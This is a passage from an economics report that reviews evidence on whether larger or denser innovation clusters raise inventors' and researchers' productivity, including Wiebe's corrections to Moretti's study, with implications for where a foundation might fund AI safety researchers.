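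When patents were weighted by citations, city size also had a clear positive effect in the version without a peak. The elasticity was 0.12, so doubling a city's size went with about 9% more citation-weighted patents per person, even with the controls. This narrows the gap with the scaling studies and suggests that large cities have a larger advantage in influential inventions than in routine ones. The penalty above one million people mostly disappears under this better measure of invention, so it is a weak basis for any decision.

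Carlino and Hunt also added each area's past patenting rate to the regression, to account for any lasting advantage that the other controls miss, such as an old university's reputation. The density elasticity fell by between 0.04 and 0.08 but did not disappear. When they used the density of scientists and engineers instead of all jobs, the estimated peak in patenting was at a density higher than any in the sample. They expected data that follow cities over time to give more reliable estimates.

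### Neighbourhoods and buildings

Averages for a metropolitan area don't show how its centre differs from its suburbs. In *The Geography of Unconventional Innovation*, Berkes and Gaetani (2021) used county subdivisions, which are small enough to separate the two, and found that patenting is less concentrated in dense places than people commonly believe. According to Ohio State University's summary of their work, *Cities beat suburbs at inspiring cutting-edge innovations* (2020), nearly three quarters of the patents came from places with fewer than 3,650 people per square mile, about the density of Palo Alto. Many came from the suburban office parks of large technology companies.

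Nextgov's *The Geography of Innovation* (2017), which reported on the research before its publication, put the best density for patenting at about 3,500 people per square mile. The earlier peak of 2,190 jobs is equivalent to about 3,300 people, using Carlino and colleagues' ratio of people to jobs. The two figures may agree partly by luck, because one is a suburb's density and the other is an average for a whole metropolitan area.

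Dense centres did have an advantage in unconventional patents, which cite earlier work from fields that inventors rarely combine. The university's example is a patent that draws on both vacuum cleaning and computing, as one for a robot vacuum cleaner might. Berkes and Gaetani attribute the advantage to informal contact. A company can arrange meetings among its own specialists in an office park, but it can't easily plan for them to meet useful people from unrelated fields.

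The pandemic tested this explanation by suddenly cutting the number of chance meetings. *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* (Gaetani, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the novelty of US patent applications by counting pairs of words that had not appeared together in any patent since 1976. In 2020 and 2021, the advantage of dense places in the most novel applications shrank by 18.5% to 22.9%. Their advantage in the number of patents did not change significantly, and neither did the novelty of typical applications. Changes in remote working and in visits to restaurants and bars, measured with smartphone data, accounted for between a third and two thirds of the decline.

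About four fifths of the advantage therefore remained after two years of much less in-person contact. Some of those applications must have come from conversations before 2020, so a longer interruption might have reduced the advantage more. Gaetani and colleagues expect the loss to be temporary, but their data end in 2021. If the pattern carries over to AI safety, density would matter most for projects that combine distant fields, such as machine learning and law, and least for work that a team has already planned.

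Distance can matter even between neighbouring streets or offices. *Taking Innovation to the Streets* (2019) compared small census areas across the contiguous United States and found that street network density may help explain differences in innovation, beyond the usual effects of location.

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 startups in one large American co-working building. The managers assigned offices from a waiting list as space became free, so startups did not choose their neighbours. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology that another startup on its floor already used if their offices were within 20 metres of each other. Beyond 20 metres, startups on the same floor were no more likely to adopt each other's technologies than startups on different floors. Shared kitchens and other common areas extended this range, and the effect of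 proximity was largest between dissimilar startups whose staff went to the same social events.

For an AI safety workspace, the floor plan and the choice of neighbours are therefore worth some thought, as is the choice of city. But the experiment measured which software tools companies adopted, and copying a neighbour's web tool is much easier than producing a new research result.

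## Does a larger cluster make the same inventor more productive?

Sorting, the movement of already productive people to larger clusters, can make cluster size appear to raise productivity even when it has no effect. Suppose one cluster has 100 inventors and another has 1,000. In both, strong inventors get two patents a year and the rest get one. If strong inventors make up 30% of the small cluster and 60% of the large one, the averages are 1.3 and 1.6 patents a year. Comparing these averages gives a cluster-size elasticity of 0.09, even though moving between the clusters changes nobody's output.

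Following the same person from one cluster to another solves this problem as long as their ability stays the same. But people often move when their careers are taking off. A Silicon Valley company wants to hire the Boise engineer who is about to have her best years, and her output would rise after the move even if she would have done equally well in Boise. Better-run companies also tend to be in large clusters, so an inventor who moves to one may produce more because of her new employer.

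### Following the same inventors

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors between 1971 and 2007. He chose the top tenth by lifetime number of patents because they patent often enough to be tracked. He divided the country into 179 areas, each a city and its surrounding region, and grouped patents into five broad fields such as computer science. The San Francisco Bay Area had 26% of American computer science inventors in 2007, or 867 times as many as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster.

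In simplified form, Moretti's equation is

ln(patents) = α ln(cluster size) + inventor's baseline + employer's baseline + city's baseline for that year + other baselines

The elasticity is α. Because each inventor has a baseline, α shows whether the same person obtains more patents than usual when their cluster is larger than usual. That can happen because they moved or because the cluster grew around them. The other baselines cover such things as a national boom in one field or a city's lasting strength in it. The estimate changed as Moretti added baselines:

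| Baselines included | Elasticity | Extra patents per inventor when the cluster doubles |
|---|---|---|
| City, year, field and type of technology | 0.052 | 3.7% |
| Each inventor added | 0.092 | 6.6% |
| Each city in each year added | 0.055 | 3.8% |
| Each employer added | 0.068 | 4.8% |

The last row is the main result, an elasticity of 0.0676. Its 95% confidence interval implies a gain of 3% to 7% each time cluster size doubles. Taken literally, the estimate means that moving from Gainesville to the Bay Area would raise a top inventor's output by 58%. Moretti's estimate for all inventors is much smaller, about 0.018.

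Adding a baseline for each inventor raised the estimate, whereas it should have lowered it if more able inventors had sorted into larger clusters. Moretti found this surprising, since it suggests that larger clusters attracted slightly less able inventors, other things equal. Lasting differences in ability therefore don't explain the result, but it could still be explained by inventors moving to larger clusters when their careers were already rising.

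The baseline for each city in each year removes anything that affects all of a city's fields at once, such as a new airport or rising rents, so the elasticity leaves out any output lost to general congestion. It also can't separate the effect of a cluster's size from that of its density, because a city's land area stays the same in the comparison.

Wiebe (2026) re-examined the study in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment* and found several errors. The American Economic Review, which published the original, has accepted the comment. Wiebe explains in a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, that the work began as a small job for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that uses Moretti's paper as its main evidence on technology clusters when making housing grants.

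One error slightly changes the elasticity itself. Moretti's code matched patents to companies inconsistently, producing a slightly different dataset each time it ran. When Wiebe made the matching consistent, the elasticity fell from 0.0676 to 0.0588, which means about 4% more patents when cluster size doubles.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the period over which patents are counted. After correcting another error, Wiebe found an elasticity of −0.09 when counting by month, 0.06 by year and 0.20 over three years. Moretti split each patent equally among its inventors, who necessarily file in the same month. Over a period that short, an inventor's co-authors make up much of the measured cluster, so a larger cluster often just means that more people share the credit, which makes the monthly figure negative. The yearly figure probably contains some of the same bias, and it rose to 0.12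 when Wiebe gave every inventor full credit for each patent.

The same inventor therefore tends to produce more in a larger cluster, although the exact figure depends on how the counting is done. Moretti's other tests are needed to judge whether the cluster causes the extra output.

### Does output rise after a move?

Economists use an *event study* to check whether inventors' output was already rising before they moved. It lines up inventors' patenting histories by the year they moved. Suppose one inventor moves to a cluster twice as large and another moves to a cluster half as large. If size matters, the first should start patenting more after the move and the second less, but their output should not diverge before it. If the first inventor's output was already rising, the later gain may have little to do with the new city.

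Moretti found that inventors' output showed no clear rise in the five years before a change in cluster size, jumped in the year of the change, and mostly stayed higher for the next five years. This is the pattern a real effect would produce. Moretti gave two reasons why research output could rise so quickly: he dated patents by when inventors applied for them, and many software and electronics projects take only months.

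Wiebe found that the model behind the event study of movers didn't use the change in cluster size caused by moving. The estimate for the year of the move was based on cluster size in every year of the inventor's record, so it reflected the general correlation between size and patenting rather than a jump at the move. Wiebe instead tested whether inventors' output changed with the difference between their average cluster size before and after moving, and found no detectable effect.

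A second version of Moretti's event study included inventors who stayed put while their clusters grew or shrank. Its code mistakenly treated an inventor's previous record as the previous year's, even if the inventor had not patented for several years in between, so an effect labelled as five years old could be up to 29 years old. When Wiebe kept only inventors with patents in 11 consecutive years, as the paper described, the number of observations fell from about 57,000 to 6,300. The estimates were similar to the original ones but too imprecise to show an effect.

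The null result for movers could mean that cluster size has no effect, but Wiebe also suggests that many of the recorded moves never happened. Patent records show where inventors live only when they file, and inventors have to be identified by name. Moretti's cleaning code removed suffixes, so Paul H. Hamisch Jr. and Sr. became one person. The database also assigns Fremont, California, to three different areas, so a resident could appear to move without leaving home. If half of the recorded moves were false, the study would find only about half of any true effect.

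### The growth of other companies

Even a correct event study wouldn't rule out a separate factor that increases both cluster size and inventors' output. Suppose a county subsidises biotechnology firms. The money attracts more biotechnologists and pays for better equipment, so the cluster and its members' output grow together although neither causes the other. Moretti's city baselines don't remove the subsidy's effect, because it is limited to one field.

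Moretti therefore looked for changes in cluster size that had causes outside the city. Microsoft, for example, had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. When Microsoft expands across the country, its Boston office will probably grow too, for reasons unrelated to how well other Boston firms are doing. Moretti used such companies' growth outside a city as an instrument to predict the growth of the cluster inside it, then checked whether inventors at *other* local companies produced more. With a full set of controls, the elasticity of inventors' output with respect to cluster size was 0.049.

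The code behind this estimate also contained an error. It should have calculated how much the number of inventors a company had outside Boston changed from one year to the next. But the data were not sorted by city, so the code subtracted figures for different cities. Once Wiebe calculated the changes within each city, the result was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Both corrected tests are compatible with a modest effect that the data are too poor to detect, but they remove Moretti's main reasons for reading the elasticity as causal. Wiebe says Moretti never answered a July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback. Moretti does not appear to have published a reply.

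### What happened in Rochester

Moretti ran one more test, and none of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns it. In 1996 Kodak, which made photographic film, employed about half of all inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital cameras then destroyed the market for film. The number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from a peak of 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007, and the total number of inventors in the city halved.

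The cause lay outside Rochester, so this is close to an experiment in shrinking a cluster. To study inventors who had never depended on film, Moretti excluded everyone at Kodak and everyone with photographic patents. He followed the remaining inventors who were in Rochester in 1996, even if they later moved away. By 2007 their output had fallen by about 19% relative to that of inventors in other cities, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 30%. The fall was larger with controls added, and it remained when Moretti excluded types of technology likely to come from Kodak's suppliers.

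But the fall is suspiciously large. With Moretti's own elasticity of 0.0676, losing half of a cluster should reduce the remaining inventors' output by about 5%. The Rochester result implies an elasticity of around 0.4, about six times as high. A sudden collapse may do more harm than gradual shrinkage, for example by closing specialist suppliers or breaking up groups of friends who work at different companies. The result may also include the effects of problems unrelated to cluster size.

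Xerox, another large Rochester employer, was also struggling in these years. Leaving out its inventors made little difference in a simpler comparison that didn't follow individuals, though that comparison had found a fall of only 6% to 9%. The other employers were much smaller (Corning filed 99 patents in 1996 and Bausch & Lomb 42), so cuts at one or two companies could have moved the average. With only one affected city, it's also hard to know how often a city's output drifts this far over 11 years for other reasons.

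The Rochester case is now the strongest evidence in Moretti's paper that cluster size has a causal effect. It is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude. It also concerns a cluster losing its dominant employer, so adding people to a healthy cluster may not produce the same effect in reverse.

### More patents or better ones?

An inventor could respond to a large cluster by filing more patents of less value, perhaps to use in lawsuits against nearby competitors. Moretti argued against this possibility because citations per patent also rose, by 6% to 7% each time cluster size doubled. Wiebe found that citations per patent fell as cluster size increased.

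Some patents have no citations, and zero has no logarithm, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to every citation count. On the resulting scale, going from no citations to one counts five times as much as going from one to ten. Moretti's result therefore mainly reflected that inventors in large clusters were more likely to receive any citations at all. With a method that treats each additional citation equally, Wiebe found about 5% fewer citations per patent when a cluster doubled.

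Part of this fall comes from another of Wiebe's corrections, which is open to question. Moretti's code split both citations and patents among co-inventors, so the two splits roughly cancelled out. Wiebe split the citations but counted patents whole. Each inventor of a patent with 10 citations is then credited with five citations if the team has two people, but only two if it has five, even though the patent is just as influential. Teams are larger in large clusters, so this measure tends to fall with cluster size even if the quality of patents stays the same.

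In Wiebe's appendix, when one citation is added to every count instead of 0.00001, the elasticity is −0.061 with Wiebe's measure and −0.023 with Moretti's. The second figure has a standard error of 0.013, so it isn't clearly different from zero. A separate measure of quality, based on how closely a patent's text resembles later patents rather than earlier ones, also showed no clear change with all of the controls.

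The data give no evidence that larger clusters produce better patents, and patents there may be slightly worse. The increase in the number of patents still outweighs any loss in quality. Weighting patents by citations reduced Wiebe's elasticity for an inventor's total output from 0.12 to 0.08, though Wiebe's method gives higher figures than Moretti's. Carlino and Hunt found that weighting by citations increased the advantage of large cities, but they compared different inventors, so sorting may explain the contrast.

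### When a top inventor arrives

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) studies what happens to the people already living somewhere when a top inventor moves in. A simple comparison would mislead, because top inventors prefer places that are already doing well. The paper avoids this problem by using differences in state income taxes. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, more of its top inventors will leave, and some will go to Silicon Valley. The tax rise has no obvious connection with how well Silicon Valley's existing inventors were doing.

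The study first estimated how tax differences affected the chance that a top inventor would move between two *commuting zones*, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. It then added up the predicted arrivals in each zone and year, and used the totals as an instrument for actual arrivals. The data cover 716 zones from 1977 to 2009 and include 9,178 moves by inventors in the top 5% for patents over the previous ten years. Three quarters of the moves crossed a state line.

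One additional arrival raised patenting by local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among inventors who didn't work for the newcomer's employer and had never invented anything with the newcomer. In an average zone, which has 86 patents a year, 6% is about five more patents. Between one and two of those would come from people with no direct link to the newcomer. This suggests that knowledge spreads beyond the newcomer's company and collaborators, as a funder of a hub would hope.

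The reported productivity gain is an increase in the total number of patents by local inventors in a zone. It may reflect additional people starting to patent as well as more patents from each person.

The percentage gain can't be the same everywhere. The zone that includes Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, received 724 top inventors over the period, or about 22 a year. If each had raised local patenting by 6%, a single year's arrivals would have more than doubled it. The average zone received one top inventor every two or three years. The 6% average mostly reflects places where such arrivals are rare, so the percentage gain per arrival must be far smaller in the largest clusters. A small percentage of Silicon Valley's output can still be many patents, so this doesn't show which place gains more in total.

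Even for a small place, 6% is hard to reconcile with Moretti's elasticity. Adding one person to a cluster of 100 increases it by 1%, which should raise everyone else's output by only 0.07%. Murata and Nakajima's figure is almost 90 times as large. Exceptional people may matter far more than the number of inventors does. The instrument may also capture the effect of other people leaving, since a tax rise that drives inventors out of New Jersey will also drive out executives and investors, some of whom will take their businesses with them. Murata and Nakajima considered corporate taxes and research credits, but these don't account for other high earners who move.

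### The employer or the city?

Moretti's measure of cluster size includes an inventor's coworkers. If Microsoft hires 500 more engineers in Seattle, an inventor at Microsoft has both a larger cluster and a larger employer. A baseline for each employer doesn't separate the effects of the two, because it stays fixed while the company grows.

*Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities* (Jin, Kermani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by linking patents to the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors. The histories show the year someone changed jobs, even if they had no patent that year, which avoids much of the uncertainty about moves in Moretti's data. But only a third of inventors could be matched to a job history.

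They first reproduced Moretti's correlation, with an elasticity of 0.096 for top inventors. They then counted only inventors at *other* companies in the city, while allowing for the size of the inventor's own employer. Output here means patents adjusted for citations, and the percentages follow from their estimates:

| Comparison | Change in an inventor's output when the number of inventors at other local companies doubles |
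|---|---|
| Between different inventors | +23% |
| Same inventor over time | +9% |
| Same inventor, with a baseline for each employer | −5% |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about −13% to +4%. Most of the apparent benefit of a big city disappears after accounting for which inventors and companies are there, as we would expect from sorting. By contrast, a 10% increase in the number of inventors at someone's own company went with a 2.2% increase in that person's output.

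This evidence is less decisive about clusters in one field, which Moretti studied. When Jin and colleagues counted only inventors in the same field at other companies, the change per doubling was close to zero, but the interval ran from about −9% to +9%, which easily includes Moretti's gain of 5%. For top inventors, the estimate was clearly negative, at about −8%, possibly because nearby companies compete with each other. A large city may also help companies hire more inventors, a benefit this comparison wouldn't count. Jin and colleagues say that cities can still offer a larger pool of skilled workers and more choice of employer.

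Evidence from scientists is useful here because, like most AI safety researchers, they produce papers rather than patents. *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025) used about 560,000 papers from 15 life science journals to follow researchers who changed institutions. It found that their output changed by 50% to 60% of the difference in average output between their old and new institutions. A biologist who moved to a university where the average scientist produces 20% more would therefore produce about 10% to 12% more. The increase would be 20% if output depended entirely on the institution, and zero if it depended entirely on the person.

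About two thirds of the institution's effect came from the presence of star researchers, defined as the top 5% at each institution. The size of the surrounding research hub made no detectable difference. Dartmouth College, in the small town of Hanover, New Hampshire, raised its scientists' output as much as equally productive institutions in New York did. *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery* (Chandra and Xu, 2025), a revised version of the paper with nearly 40,000 movers, reached the same conclusion. It also found that more productive scientists tend to work at institutions that raise their output more (a correlation of 0.3).

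The 50% to 60% may not apply to other kinds of research. A similar study of university scientists by Lerner and colleagues, which Chandra and Xu discuss, attributed only about a fifth of the differences in commercially useful knowledge to the university. Life scientists also depend on their institution's laboratories and equipment, whereas many AI safety researchers can run experiments from anywhere on rented computers. And scientists don't move at random. Someone who moves to a better university may have been hired for a promising project, and work that was already under way would then be wrongly attributed to the university.

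The studies by Jin and colleagues and by Chandra and Xu used different people, outputs and methods, but both found that the organisation matters more than the city around it. Murata and Nakajima, however, found a gain of 4% among people who had no direct link to the newcomer, which suggests that the surrounding cluster also matters. These findings are compatible if an exceptional arrival helps strangers while an ordinary increase in headcount does little for them. Murata and Nakajima's method is also less vulnerable to sorting than the one behind Jin and colleagues' city estimates, which is a good reason not to assume that a cluster has no benefit. The evidence seems to support a gain of between zero and 5% for an ordinary researcher with a given employer when the surrounding cluster doubles, with the lower half of that range more likely.

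A foundation choosing between two cities should therefore look first at the organisations that would employ its researcher, especially their senior people. If the employers in Berkeley and Denver were equally strong, these studies give little reason to expect the researcher to produce much more in Berkeley. In practice, though, most strong employers are in a few hubs.

The distinction between employer and city is also less clear in AI safety than at Kodak or Dartmouth. The average technical organisation has about nine staff, so most of a researcher's potential colleagues work for someone else, sometimes at the next desk in a shared workspace. Such a workspace may function more like a single institution than a city of separate companies, but none of these studies tested such an arrangement.

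## What one more researcher adds: average, marginal and total returns

Suppose ten researchers in one city publish 20 papers a year, or two each. An eleventh joins and publishes 1.5. The newcomer also catches other people's mistakes early, so the original ten publish 0.3 more papers between them. The city's total rises by 1.8, to 21.8. Output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.98, even though the newcomer made everyone else more productive.

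The foundation choosing between Berkeley and Denver wants to know the *marginal return* (1.8), the change in total output from adding one researcher, including the effect on everyone else. It can differ from both the newcomer's own output (1.5) and the average (2). None of the studies of inventors measured it directly, but a cluster-size elasticity implies a value for it.

### From elasticity to marginal return

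Take a cluster of S equally able researchers who each produce S^α, where α is the cluster-size elasticity. (The unit is whatever a lone researcher would produce.) Multiplying by the number of researchers gives total output:

Y = S × S^α = S^(1+α)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

dY/dS = (1 + α)S^α = S^α + αS^α

The newcomer produces S^α, the same as everyone else. The remaining αS^α is the spillover, because one more person raises the output of each of the S existing researchers by αS^(α−1).

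Now compare a cluster of 100 with one of 1,000, using Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676. To keep the numbers simple, let each researcher in the smaller cluster produce one patent a year:

| Patents a year | Cluster of 100 | Cluster of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's own output | 1.000 | 1.168 |
| Gain to each existing researcher | 0.00068 | 0.00008 |
| Gain to all existing researchers | 0.068 | 0.079 |
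| Marginal return | 1.068 | 1.247 |

The newcomer adds about 17% more in the larger cluster. Each existing researcher there gains much less from the arrival, but there are ten times as many of them, so their combined gain is slightly larger.

The phrase "diminishing returns" can therefore be confusing. Moretti notes that an elasticity this small implies "a very concave function" for output per inventor, meaning that each extra colleague raises it by less than the one before. But total output, S^1.0676, curves slightly upwards, so each additional researcher adds a little more than the last.

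The spillover is also small next to the newcomer's own work, which makes up 94% of the marginal return in both clusters. Spillovers become large only when many people arrive or leave together. Moretti estimated that Microsoft's presence raised the output of other computer scientists in Seattle by about 8%, compared with 0.3% for the average company in an average city.

The advantage of the larger cluster depends entirely on α being positive:

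| Elasticity | Marginal return in a cluster of 100 | Marginal return in a cluster of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0676 | 1.068 | 1.247 | +17% |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.900 | 0.715 | −21% |

At an elasticity of zero, a newcomer produces one patent whatever the cluster's size and doesn't affect anyone else's output. At −0.1, they produce less in a larger cluster and also lower other people's output, as might happen if everyone were chasing the same few ideas. Returns are then diminishing, because each arrival adds less than the one before, but total output still rises. It stops rising only at an elasticity of −1, where ten times as many researchers produce no more than before.

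These comparisons assume that the two clusters differ only in size. If one also has better employers, its figures rise in proportion to the advantage those employers give. The marginal return is then (1 + α) times the output of a typical researcher there, if the newcomer is equally able. This excludes high output that comes from sorting, because moving there won't give a newcomer the talent of the people already there.

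### When moving a researcher changes nothing

When someone moves from the cluster of 100 to the cluster of 1,000, they produce 0.168 more patents a year. Their new colleagues together produce 0.079 more, and their old colleagues together produce 0.068 less. These effects on colleagues nearly cancel out, so the total rise of about 0.18 is almost entirely the mover's own gain.

If the foundation instead brings in someone who would otherwise not work in the field, no other cluster loses a member, so the field gains the whole marginal return of 1.247 patents in the larger cluster or 1.068 in the smaller one. Choosing the larger cluster still adds only 0.18 patents. A hub that grows by attracting people from other hubs may therefore seem to add much more to the field than it does.

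Economists have studied the same problem in policies that subsidise particular regions. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that began building dams, roads and canals in a poor part of the American South in 1933. They derived a condition for when moving a worker from place i to place j raises national output:

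(Yⱼ/Lⱼ)(s + σⱼ) > (Yᵢ/Lᵢ)(s + σᵢ)

Y/L is output per worker, σ is the elasticity of local productivity with respect to the density of manufacturing jobs, and s is the exponent on labour in the production function. The exponent s is below 1 because factories also need capital and land. Setting s to 1 gives the comparison of marginal returns in the two research clusters.

If output per worker and the elasticity are the same in both places, the destination gains exactly what the origin loses. Kline and Moretti concluded that this is roughly what happened to spillovers in the Tennessee Valley. Manufacturing employment there kept growing faster than in similar regions for four decades after the subsidies ended, which suggests that factories benefited from having others nearby. But the estimated elasticity was about the same everywhere, so losses elsewhere offset those benefits. The programme still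 passed their cost-benefit test because the dams and roads directly raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%.

Glaeser and Gottlieb (2008) had reached a similar result in theory in *The Economics of Place-Making Policies*. They concluded that a government can't decide which places to subsidise just from knowing that spillovers exist. It would also have to know where spillovers are strongest, and they thought economists had little idea. Without that knowledge, they argued, a policy favouring some places is as likely to do harm as good.

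Their result differs from the 17% advantage in the two-cluster example, where the elasticity is also constant, because workers in their models move until every place is equally attractive. If two places are equally pleasant, wages and output per worker must also be equal, so moving people gains nothing. If the more productive place is less pleasant, moving people there raises output but makes their lives worse by an equivalent amount. A foundation that cares mainly about research might accept this, although it would probably have to pay higher salaries to persuade people to move.

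Fajgelbaum and Gaubert (2025), in *Place-Based Policies*, argue that moving workers to high-wage places creates a net gain even if the spillover elasticity is the same everywhere, because the value of a spillover is the elasticity multiplied by the wage. With an elasticity of 0.05, a worker creates spillovers worth $5,000 where the wage is $100,000 and $3,000 where it is $60,000. A government can use transfers to share the net gain with everyone. The earlier models showed no gain because they ruled out transfers between places.

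A grant that pays a researcher to live somewhere is such a transfer, so this argument fits the foundation's case better. It favours the more productive place only if spillovers are positive on balance. Fajgelbaum and Gaubert list exceptions that would favour the less productive place, such as strong congestion or a higher elasticity there. Another exception is that skilled people may help less skilled ones, which makes skilled people more useful where they are scarce. For example, an experienced AI safety researcher might help others more in a city with many beginners and no mentors.

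### Do large clusters have larger spillovers?

A constant elasticity is an assumption, and it could plausibly be wrong. The benefits of size might run out in the largest clusters, or they might start only once a cluster has enough people. If both are true, output per person would follow an S-shaped curve as the cluster grows.

Moretti tested whether the elasticity varies with cluster size by dividing clusters into four size groups and estimating it for each. The estimates ranged only from 0.070 in the smallest group to 0.082 in the largest, so he treated the elasticity as constant.

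Wiebe found that a coding error had hidden most of the variation. The code let the slope of the line relating output to cluster size differ between the groups, but made all four lines start from the same height. Letting each group have its own starting level changed the results considerably:

| Size group | Original method | Corrected | Corrected, with clusters grouped across all fields and years |
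|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.060 | 0.019 | −0.007 |
| Second quarter | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| Third quarter | 0.062 | 0.148 | 0.175 |
| Largest quarter | 0.069 | 0.143 | 0.219 |

The original method gives slightly different numbers here because Wiebe ran it on a reconstructed dataset. The first two columns of estimates rank each cluster against others in the same field and year, so a "large" cluster in a small field may have few people. The last column ranks all clusters together.

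The elasticity also equals the spillover from a newcomer divided by the newcomer's own output. On the corrected estimates, someone joining one of the smallest clusters raises their colleagues' total output by about 2% of what the newcomer produces, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In one of the largest clusters, the figure is about 14%. Moving a top inventor from a small cluster to a large one would therefore help the new colleagues considerably more than it hurt the old ones.

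This looks like the lower part of an S-shaped curve, with no sign that the benefits run out at the top. The third and fourth groups have almost the same elasticity when clusters are ranked within their field. But Carlino and colleagues estimated that patenting stops rising in the densest metropolitan areas. Both findings can be right, because Moretti's method leaves out general congestion.

If small clusters gain little from one more person, calculating the return on a single hire could make a new hub look worse than it is. The fifth researcher in Denver might help none of the others, even if the fiftieth would help them all. The foundation would need to compare the cost of the whole group with its total output, and to consider whether enough people would come.

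Splitting credit among co-authors may explain part of the pattern. It made the elasticity negative when Wiebe counted patents by month. Co-authors make up much of a small cluster, so the same bias would probably lower the estimates for small clusters and exaggerate the difference between them and large ones. Repeating the size comparison with full credit for every inventor would test this.

### Top inventors and everyone else

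The estimates above are for the top tenth of inventors. Moretti found that the elasticity was higher among the top 1% and the top 0.5%, and concluded that the best inventors gain the most from large clusters. Wiebe found an elasticity of −0.0346 for the bottom 90%. At that elasticity, an inventor in this group produces about 8% less in a cluster of 1,000 than in a cluster of 100.

The negative effect was concentrated in the smallest quarter of clusters, where the elasticity was −0.068. In the largest quarter it was 0.055, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Wiebe suggests that more productive inventors crowd out the others, but the division of credit among co-authors could also explain some of the effect.

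An arrival can therefore help some colleagues and hurt others. Suppose top inventors have an elasticity of 0.0588, Wiebe's overall estimate for them, and the rest have −0.0346. One more person then raises the group's combined output only if top inventors produce more than 37% of its patents (0.0346 ÷ (0.0346 + 0.0588) = 0.37). They probably do, since they account for about 46% of the yearly records in these regressions and presumably an even larger share of the patents. If so, the combined effect is positive but smaller than the estimate for top inventors alone.

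A single elasticity combines a new researcher's own output with their effect on other researchers' output. An ordinary newcomer may produce less in the large cluster than in the small one but still help the leading researchers there. To know whether the hub is the better choice for one hire, a foundation has to add the two effects.

The data are less clear about whether better inventors also do more for the people around them. When Moretti gave more weight to prolific or highly cited inventors in measuring cluster size, the elasticity roughly doubled. After correcting how the code assigned people to clusters and divided credit, Wiebe got values between 0.023 and 0.075, some below the ordinary estimate and some above it. The main evidence that exceptional inventors matter more when they arrive is still Murata and Nakajima's finding that one top inventor raised local patenting by 6%.

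### What if every cluster were the same size?

To estimate what clustering adds nationally, Moretti calculated how many patents American inventors would have produced in 2007 if each field had spread its inventors equally across all cities. In the two-cluster example, spreading people equally means moving 450 from the cluster of 1,000 to the cluster of 100, which leaves 550 in each. Output per person rises by 12% in the cluster that grew and falls by 4% in the one that shrank. Total output falls by 2.7%, from 1,268 patents to 1,234, because many more people started in the large cluster.

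The loss was about 11% across all American cities and fields, and was largest in semiconductors (15%) and computer science (13%). Output per computer scientist would have fallen by 23% in the San Francisco Bay Area and risen by 23% in Memphis.

Moretti also reports that closing only half of the gap between each cluster and the average would reduce patents by just 2.5%. This looks too low. With a constant positive elasticity, the first moves reduce patents the most, because the clusters are furthest apart at the start. Closing half the gap must therefore cause at least half the loss from closing all of it, or about 5.6%. In the two-cluster example, closing half the gap reduces patents by 2.1%, and closing all of it reduces them by 2.7%. The calculation probably weighted each cluster by its original number of inventors, which would leave out part of the loss among those who moved.

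Wiebe corrected three other problems. The original calculation applied an elasticity for top inventors to all inventors. It also measured each cluster as a share of its field, and raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so a larger elasticity meant lower output. Finally, it used the size-group elasticities that came from the faulty code. Correcting the elasticities made the most difference:

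| Calculation | Patents lost | Patents lost, alternative method | Citation-weighted patents lost, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top inventors, one elasticity | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Top inventors, elasticity varies with cluster size | 24% or 35% | 45% | 24% |
| All inventors, elasticity varies with type and cluster size | 22% | 32% | 12% |

The 24% in the first column of results comes from ranking clusters within each field and year, while the 35% comes from ranking them all together. The alternative method is a regression that can include patents with no citations, which Wiebe needed for the citation weighting. The fair way to judge the effect of weighting is therefore to compare the last two columns. Weighting reduces the losses by between a quarter and three fifths, since patents from larger clusters tend to receive fewer citations each on Wiebe's measure. In *Moretti replication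 published in AER*, Wiebe notes that the quality-adjusted loss is similar to Moretti's original figure.

That agreement is partly luck, and the larger losses may be partly a product of how they were calculated. The corrected regression gives each size group its own starting level as well as its own elasticity, but the formula in Wiebe's appendix for adding up national output includes only the elasticities. If the calculation followed the formula, predicted output jumps wherever one size group ends and the next begins. At 100 people, for example, an elasticity of 0.089 gives 1.5 patents per inventor and one of 0.148 gives 2.0. There is no reason to expect a real jump at that size, and the artificial one could account for much of the increase in the estimated loss from 9% to 24% or 35%.

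Without those starting levels, the answer also depends on whether inventors are counted singly or in thousands, which should make no difference. A similar problem affected a well-known estimate by Hsieh and Moretti that relaxing land-use rules in three productive American cities would raise national output by 3.7%. Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, found coding errors in that study and showed that its model's results depended on the unit used for population. In a version without that dependence, the gain was about a hundredth as large.

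The estimates with a single elasticity avoid the jumps, so the patent counts more reasonably suggest a loss of about 10% than 24% or 35%. Even the 10% estimate is valid only if cluster size causes the extra output, which Wiebe's corrected tests did not confirm. If the true elasticity is zero, spreading inventors evenly would cause no loss.

The same uncertainty applies to a single hire. Going from a cluster of 100 to one of 1,000 takes a little more than three doublings. If each doubling adds zero to 5%, as the studies of individual inventors suggest, a newcomer would add zero to 17% more in the larger cluster than in the smaller one, and probably less than 9%.

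## Crowding among researchers: duplicated work and competition for posts

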